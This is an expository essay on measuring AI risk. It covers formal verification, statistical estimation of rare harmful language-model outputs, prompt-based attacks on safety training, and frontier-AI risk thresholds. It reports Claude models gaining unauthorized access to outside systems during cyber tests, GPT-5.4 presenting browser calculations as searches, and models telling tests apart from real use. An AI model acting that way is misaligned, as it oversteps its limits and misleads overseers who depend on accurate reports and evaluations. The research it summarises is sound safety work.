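Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has one for any machine operating in the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. It could rule out certain bugs, but not a broken transistor or a bad landing site. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, a mission with perfect software would still have about a 40% chance of failure.

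Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, one might have to simulate years of activity in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The starting data would be just as hard to get, since a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by another critic, compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

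Even a correct proof might not apply to the machine someone is using. A buyer can't easily confirm that a synthesis machine's circuits match the ones in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all. Dickson concludes that guarantees based on proof would need continuous physical inspection.

One commenter replied that Dickson treats the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as the same as Tegmark and Omohundro's, and attacks a task that nobody needs to perform. A synthesis machine can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and engineers could try to prove that its software never makes a sequence on the list, without simulating a human body. Omohundro, replying to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expects much more dangerous adversaries and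 AI systems that are far better at mathematics within a decade, so the slow adoption of formal methods in the past is a poor guide.

The commenter is right about narrow properties, which are often worth proving. But a proof about a list of dangerous sequences doesn't cover a dangerous sequence nobody has listed, or a customer who orders harmless fragments and joins them. Dickson's argument therefore succeeds against any promise that a machine can't contribute to harm. It is weaker against Dalrymple and colleagues, because Dickson reads them as promising failure rates of zero while also quoting their aim of keeping risk below "a conservatively specified bound".

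### Britain's programme changes direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

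Progress in AI made parts of the plan out of date. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had stopped a competition for a team to develop specialized AI for the programme because it now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

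The Safeguarded AI programme now focuses mainly on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but existing ones will run to their scheduled end. The programme finishes at the end of 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. Proof also has its best record in software, because a programming language can define exactly what a program does, while no equation defines a power grid as completely. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, including the small operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that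 proof can protect a deployed machine from a particular kind of failure. Because ARIA has moved away from physical systems, it will provide less evidence about the harder cases, where the model has to describe weather, wear and people.

### When proof becomes cheap

Proofs about large systems used to take so much expert labour that few organizations could afford them, but that is changing quickly. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean, a proof language, in 24 days. Nine days after the announcement, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in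 Lean* did the same for a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every logical step, so nobody has to trust the agents. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also report an error that human readers had missed in a published argument for an important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They proved the theorem another way. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. In safety research, by contrast, the theorem that was supposed to guarantee safety with probability one for noisy systems was itself false, and its proof relied on a faulty induction that a checker like Lean's would have rejected.

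Faster proofs could also help with systems that keep changing. The delivery robot needed a new certificate each time it learned something. This is impractical if experts need a year to produce each certificate, but it might be practical if agents can produce one overnight.

A theorem in group theory, however, doesn't depend on how sensors or pilots behave, so its definitions in Lean only have to match what mathematicians mean. For a safety proof, someone must also find out whether real aircraft behave like the ones in the model, which Lean's kernel can't check. Ammann expects that as proof gets easier, the need for trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine them.

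Ord and colleagues warned about flaws in theory, model and calculation. A perfect proof checker removes only the calculation errors. If all three kinds of flaw are equally likely, about two-thirds of the doubt remains.

### A proved one in a billion

Suppose engineers prove that a controller has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal accident in a year. They put the chance that their model omits an important hazard at 1 in 1,000. If it does, they think the chance of a fatal accident in that year is 1 in 100. The formula that Ord and colleagues use for flawed arguments then gives

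P(accident) ≤ (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻² × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The total is about 10,000 times the proved figure. Even if the engineers proved that the risk within the model was zero, the total would fall by only 0.01%. To bring the total down to two in a billion, they would have to put the chance that the model omits something at one in ten million. The inputs are judgements, and other engineers might choose different ones, but few could defend such a low chance of omission for a new system in busy airspace.

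The proof is still worth having. If the controller would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident through bad advice alone, the proof makes it about a hundred times safer.

An average of 10⁻⁵ also doesn't show how the accidents would be distributed. Suppose 10,000 aircraft use the same controller. The expected number of fatal accidents in a year is 0.1, but because all the aircraft share the same model, the accidents would not be spread out at about one every ten years. There is a 99.9% chance that the model is complete, in which case there will almost certainly be no accidents, and a 0.1% chance that the same omission affects the entire fleet and causes about 100.

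Monitoring the aircraft might reduce this risk, though more effort on the proof would not. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare sensor readings with the model's predictions and flag differences that could affect safety. If a monitor caught nine in ten omitted hazards in time for a backup controller to prevent the accident, the total risk would fall to about one in a million. Grounding the whole fleet after the first unexplained near-miss could also prevent many of the 100 accidents.

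## Language models and rare harmful outputs

The ACAS Xu networks choose among five pieces of advice, and the same inputs always produce the same choice. A language model instead writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, usually at random.

### How a model draws its words

At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, based on the text so far. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score *z* gets the probability e^*z* divided by the sum of e^*z* over all tokens. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and −10, their probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and 1 in 3.7 million. The program draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

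Since e^*z* is positive for every *z*, no token has a probability of exactly zero unless the computer rounds a tiny value down. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string the vocabulary can spell has some chance of appearing. Safety training lowers the scores of harmful continuations, but no finite score makes them impossible. Developers can also lower the "temperature", a number that the program divides all the scores by before computing probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the third token's chance falls to about 1 in 11 trillion.

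### Strings, meanings and effects

The program can be set up to never draw unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 99%, and discards the rest. This makes the third token in the example above impossible. An output rule can also block every response that contains a listed phrase.

This is true of strings, and for some systems that is enough. A model that may answer only "yes" or "no" can't write instructions for making a poison. But the harm a general-purpose assistant can do depends on what its responses mean, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Even if every token in a 20-token sentence had a 50% chance of following the ones before it, that exact sentence would have a probability of only about one in a million. A rule that blocks it still allows every other wording. Jones, Tong and colleagues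 (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test for one harmful sentence misses the same instructions in a different word order.

Discarding unlikely tokens doesn't help either when the harmful continuation is likely. Greedy decoding, the most extreme version, always takes the highest-scoring token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models that had been trained to refuse them. They collected one greedy response to each request and 10,000 random ones, and used another model to judge which were harmful.

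| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding therefore produced far fewer harmful responses, but still some. The right-hand column may be somewhat too high, because 10,000 responses give the judge many chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one harmless response in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests even for a model that never produced a harmful response. Olmo's figure suggests the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

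Whether the output of an agent, a model that acts through software tools, is harmful depends on where it is used as well as what the text means. A command to delete a folder can be routine on one computer but disastrous on another. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that single tokens are easy to filter, while the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs and interaction with the world. Engineers can sometimes prevent the harmful effect directly, for example by giving the agent no permission to delete anything. This works like the small reservoir in the insulin pump, but it fails if somebody sets the permissions wrongly.

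### Once in a billion, a billion times a day

If a model gives a harmful response once in a billion times and produces a billion responses a day, it will give one harmful response a day on average. If harmful responses are independent, the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. This volume is realistic, since Angell and colleagues put the use of language models at billions of queries a day. But a test of a million prompts would have a 99.9% chance of showing no harmful responses. By the rule of three, that result is also compatible with a rate of three in a million, which would mean 3,000 harmful responses a day.

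Precise estimates require a lot of testing even for much more common failures. To measure a failure rate with a standard error of 1% of its value, a tester needs to observe about 10,000 failures. If one response in 10,000 fails, that takes about 100 million responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports roughly this precision at error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with far less testing, using a method that learns which inputs tend to cause errors and concentrates on them.

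### Estimating rates too low to observe

Oversampling failures makes them look more common than they are, but importance sampling corrects for this. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in a million times, and researchers alter a copy so that it does so once in ten. They draw 1,000 responses from the copy and get about 100 harmful ones. For each of these, they calculate how many times more likely the copy was to produce it than the original was. If the copy was 100,000 times more likely, they count the response as 1/100,000 of a failure. The total is 0.001 failures in 1,000 responses, or one in a million. The estimate will usually be too low if the copy hardly ever produces some kinds of harmful response that the original does.

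Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on tiny language models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random text of eight kinds and asked how often a given token would get the highest score. The true rates were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they found by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. The estimation methods were allowed only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations without finding a single example of the failure. Both beat plain sampling. (At a rate of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four occurrences, so the "true" rates of the rarest tokens were rough.)

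Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolating from activations because importance sampling depends on finding failures. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true rates before scoring the methods, but nobody would know those rates in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed this step. On the same kind of small model, they found the best method depends on which errors are penalized more. Their own method did better on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method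 could score better because it tends to overestimate, so an auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

Newer work uses larger models and whole responses. Angell and colleagues altered their models' activations to make harmful responses more common, then reweighted the results. They could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

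In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures using only a model's responses. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A tester might find the prompts that cause the worst tenth of responses, explore similar prompts, find the worst tenth of those, and repeat. Six such steps reach the worst one in a million responses. They applied the method to ten open models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 responses. The failures they measured were excessively long responses and, for the open models, endless repetition. The probabilities changed substantially when they changed the random generator that produced the prompts, and they say their figures do not estimate how often the failures occur in real use.

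These methods also depend on good examples of rare failures. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests ways of generating realistic ones. None of the earlier training methods it tested beats the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears, then training a copy of the model on those examples. The baseline doesn't work if sampling never produces the behaviour.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

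Jones and colleagues asked what a small test can reveal about a much larger number of queries. Their method relies on the fact that a query that has never caused a failure may still have a measurable probability of doing so:

1. For each test query, measure the probability *p* that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each *p* into the score −ln(−ln *p*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line at the top end.
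4. Fit that line and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries has a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 has a probability of one in ten. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure, even though a deployment of 100,000 would include a query that fails regularly.

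The tests used machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because calculating it takes little computation. A smaller experiment that counted any response with a telltale keyword also produced accurate forecasts.

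Nobody has shown that the line stays straight at the scale of real deployments. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most about a 1,000-fold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a million-fold increase. They expect the method to extend that far, but all the forecasts rest on ten points. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and the simulated users did not adapt to the model's responses. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from about 2,300 queries to about 5,400. They split the queries at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes forecasting easier.

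OpenAI has checked forecasts against real use, but only for more common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write another. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these responses and compared the rates with those after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2.

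For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion responses a day, a failure just below that threshold would happen about 5,000 times a day.

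### A theorem about prompts

All these rates depend on which prompts people send. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can make a very rare behaviour likely. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved, and define three quantities:

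- *α* is the badly behaved source's share of the mixture before any prompt. It must be greater than zero.
- *β* measures how easy it is to tell the sources apart. In text from the bad source, each new sentence must favour that source over the good one by a factor of more than e^*β* on average (strictly, the average logarithm of the factor must exceed *β*), no matter how long the text already is.
- *γ* describes how bad the bad source is. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the bad source's average score must be at most *γ*, a negative number, after any prompt.

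The theorem says that for any *ε* greater than zero, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below *γ* + *ε*. The prompt needs at most about

(1/*β*)(ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

sentences.

The reason is the same as in a case of disputed authorship. Suppose a bad author wrote one document in a billion, and each sentence of a document favours that author by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The odds are still about two to one against the bad author after four sentences, but more than 70 to one in favour after five. A model that matches its continuation to the preceding text shifts its weight between the sources in the same way. With *α* at one in a billion, *β* = 5 and *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of 4.9 sentences. If training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, the prompt needs only about 1.4 more sentences.

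The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. A model could write a harmful sentence with probability one in a billion at every step, whatever the text before it. Every harmful string would be possible, but no prompt would make one more likely. Such a model has no persistently bad source with a fixed share of the mixture, because the chance of staying bad shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. The theorem doesn't follow from softmax alone. It applies to models whose behaviour depends on context in the way the mixture describes, and the behaviour of real models does depend heavily on context.

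Wolf and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 2, an open model with safety training, and found that it lost its good behaviour within a few sentences. They couldn't extract a bad source from the model, so they trained a second model to stand in for one. They also estimated that *β* was about five times larger after safety training, and conjectured that training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

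Changing how the system picks its output doesn't remove the problem. Wolf and colleagues note that the result also holds for greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, because the prompt changes which tokens are likely. They also proved a version for best-of-*n* sampling, where the system writes *n* responses and returns the best behaved. Best-of-*n* lengthens the prompt needed to produce harmful output by only (ln *n*)/*β* sentences, or about 1.4 for *n* = 1,000 and *β* = 5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later calculated the most that any alignment method can improve a model's responses for a given amount of change to the model, and found that best-of-*n* comes close to that limit. A method can therefore be nearly optimal on average and still be vulnerable to the prompts in the theorem.

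The proof covers only the next sentence from a fixed model working alone. It doesn't cover a separate filter that reads prompts and responses, or show how hard it is to find a prompt that elicits harmful output. A strict limit on prompt length could help in theory, but few people would use an assistant that capped prompts at four sentences.

### When someone is looking for the failure

If one prompt in a billion always causes a language model to fail, ordinary users will hardly ever send it, but a person who finds it can cause the failure every time and tell others. The average failure rate in ordinary use is then a poor guide to how many failures to expect. That number depends on how many people are searching for such prompts, how much effort a search takes and how quickly the developer notices.

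The wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful response, even when nobody is trying to get around the model's training. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase their requests in 25 ordinary ways. For one request to Phi-4, rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a factor of 300 million. The lower figure is far too small to check with the 10,000 responses they had, but they confirmed by plain sampling that the riskiest wordings produced harmful responses sooner.

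Repeated attempts also make a harmful response more likely, because even a small chance on each try adds up over thousands of tries. The same person makes these attempts deliberately and stops only after succeeding or giving up, so they are not independent accidents spread across many users.

### When a test doesn't resemble real use

A measured frequency can also mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. The model labelled almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations simulated by replaying real ones. Replay therefore removes most of the obvious clues. It is harder for agents, because the test must also imitate the files, websites and other systems they act on.

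Developers can also be wrong about the environment in which a model is running. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The same actions would have been harmless in the planned sealed environment.

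Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July. The company then regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

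The incidents show that a frequency means little unless the situation is described. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs with incidents of this severity, or one in 69 million. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven, or one in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

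Even those last figures are hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on real systems, but Anthropic can't safely run the experiment needed to find out. Its pre-release audits had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this serious, partly because it had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests, and says that building evaluations that represent real deployment remains an open research problem.

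## Limits on acceptable risk for frontier AI

A developer that could measure every rare failure would still have to decide how many to accept. Regulators made that decision for airliners and published a number. The European Union instead requires developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to set their own limits on acceptable risk.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. Under Article 9, the company that provides the system must reduce its risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). The company must also test the system against "prior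 defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it has to choose numbers before it sees the results. The article doesn't specify those numbers or who judges whether the risk is acceptable, and in practice the company judges first.

Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

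Providers of new general-purpose models have had to follow the EU AI Act's rules since August 2025, while providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission has been able to impose fines, demand access to models and order recalls since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

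Developers can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Commitment 4 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deals with acceptance criteria. A developer that signs agrees to:

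1. Define tiers for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer may add estimates of risk.
2. Explain how using the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. Compare the model with the tiers, allowing a safety margin.
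4. Go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise the developer has to add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

The safety margin allows for mistakes in the assessment, for improvements in the model afterwards and for people getting around the safeguards. It must be "appropriate", but the Code gives no figure. Suppose a developer treats a score of 60% on a test of virology skills as the start of a dangerous tier. Its past tests underestimated models by up to 10 points because the testers didn't draw out their full ability, and it expects new software tools to add another 5 points after release. The developer should then treat a model that scores 45% as having reached the tier.

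Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its own model meets them. The main check is a report to the EU's AI Office, in which the developer must justify its decision in detail and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Officials can challenge weak reasoning, but they may never see a probability, because the Code lets developers estimate a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

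### Capability thresholds

The Code's tiers follow what developers were already doing. Most developers have capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger extra safeguards once a model has them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these thresholds as the most common approach in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on how they handle severe risks.

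Developers word their safety thresholds quite differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three leading developers' frameworks treat cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a "High" threshold for a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, applies when a model gives enough help with attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to a limit on risk, although it gives no figure for "severe". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no cyber threshold, though the company still tests for the ability to help with cyberattacks.

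Developers use capability thresholds because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how much harm will follow. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well their targets defend themselves. A model that only 50 vetted security teams can use poses less risk than an identical one that anyone can download.

Capability thresholds also don't show whether the safeguards they trigger are strong enough. A filter that stops 99% of misuse attempts lets one through in 100 attempts, but 10,000 in a million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can tell how much safeguards reduce risk under current frameworks, because developers don't measure that risk.

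### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

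No company scored 25% or higher for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many risk thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also scored near zero for committing to look for risks that nobody had identified yet.

The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. But the benchmark isn't the whole explanation, because a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Such a company would score 75% on governance, which includes who can veto a release, against a median of 20%, so companies could improve their governance greatly by copying one another. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, because no company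 has a good method for the others to copy.

The law may even encourage vague commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a company that has promised only that it "may consider" a pause is unlikely to violate that promise.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unresolved problems by cause. Some persist because experts disagree about the science, and others because AI practice conflicts with established risk management or because companies don't follow practices that experts agree on.

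The review shows that some standard risk management methods fit frontier AI badly. Risk management normally starts from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its abilities change with the prompts and tools people give it. Most organizations also don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions, and they warn that a stage of risk management with few listed problems may just be one researchers have barely studied.

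### Marginal and absolute risk

A limit can apply to the absolute risk of some harm, meaning the risk from every cause, or to the marginal risk, meaning the part that a particular AI model adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends limiting marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse. Suppose a new model would raise the number of successful ransomware attacks on hospitals from 1,000 a year to 1,020. The absolute risk would be 1,020 attacks a year and the marginal risk would be 20. Withholding the model would prevent only those 20, so it makes little sense to judge the release by the other 1,000.

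Some dangers would not exist without AI. If an AI system escaped human control and attacked hospitals on its own, all the resulting harm would come from AI, so the marginal risk (the risk AI adds) would equal the absolute risk.

Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on marginal risk should be a number of cases, not a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

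The choice of baseline can defeat the purpose of the limit. Suppose each release may add at most 20 attacks a year, and each developer measures from the current level. After ten releases there could be 200 more attacks a year, although no developer has exceeded the limit. A developer can also argue that criminals already have a rival's model, so releasing an equally capable one adds no risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

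Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world "without generative AI", so the baseline doesn't rise with each release. But it gets harder to estimate every year, because nobody can observe such a world any more.

### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues suggest a form for numerical limits. Under such a limit, for example, a model must not raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They leave both numbers blank because they think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set them.

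Whoever sets a limit on acceptable risk must first decide which harms count, over what period and where. A limit that covers fewer routes to harm should be stricter. American regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total. The period matters too, because a one-year limit might miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

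Regulators have often based their risk limits on those used in other industries. Many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year, but they agree much less on the acceptable probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people. For such accidents, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of one in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of one in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator could use either as a precedent, although they differ by a factor of 100,000.

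The alternative is to weigh the risks against the benefits directly. Shipping regulators did this by using company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculating aviation's revenue per death, and applying the same ratio to ships. This method would work poorly for AI because the developer's revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for all developers. For misuse, they base the threshold on expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the probability of success and the harm per success. An attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so the effects of small improvements at each stage multiply.

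Suppose criminals attempt a five-stage attack 1,000 times a year, each stage works half the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $2 million. About 3% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $62.5 million a year. If a model raises the success rate of each stage to 60% and the number of attempts to 1,500, the expected harm rises to about $233 million. The marginal harm is about $171 million, although neither change looks large on its own. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model, since restricted access exposes fewer victims than public access, and free downloads may expose even more.

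Estimates of expected harm rely on very uncertain inputs. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1% increase could mean anything from $1 billion to $10 billion. They chose many of the other inputs for illustration. For biological weapons, they concluded that there is too little evidence to support any number. Because AI that automates AI research has no single route to harm, they did not use expected harm for it and instead proposed a threshold based on whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress.

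### What the risk models have produced

Murray and colleagues, whose core team is mostly from the research organization SaferAI, built the more detailed set of cyber models. They described nine kinds of attack, each with its own number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chances of success and damage. For each kind, they estimated the harm without AI and how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. A simulation then combined the estimates thousands of times to give a range of possible annual damage.

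In seven of the nine cases, the results suggest that the AI available in 2025 already increased the risk. A model that could reliably solve every benchmark task would increase it considerably further. No single cause dominated, as AI increased the number of attackers in some cases and made attacks more successful or more damaging in others.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions yet, and the experts' answers support this advice. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a limit is meant to catch. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk than the experts did, with more confidence, and the gap widened on harder tasks. A developer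 that replaced its experts with language models to save money would probably get more reassuring results.

The models are more useful for locating the source of a disagreement, which ratings such as "moderate" and "high" don't reveal. If two experts differ tenfold on the annual damage, the breakdown shows whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and researchers can then look for evidence on that point.

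### Should the limits be numbers?

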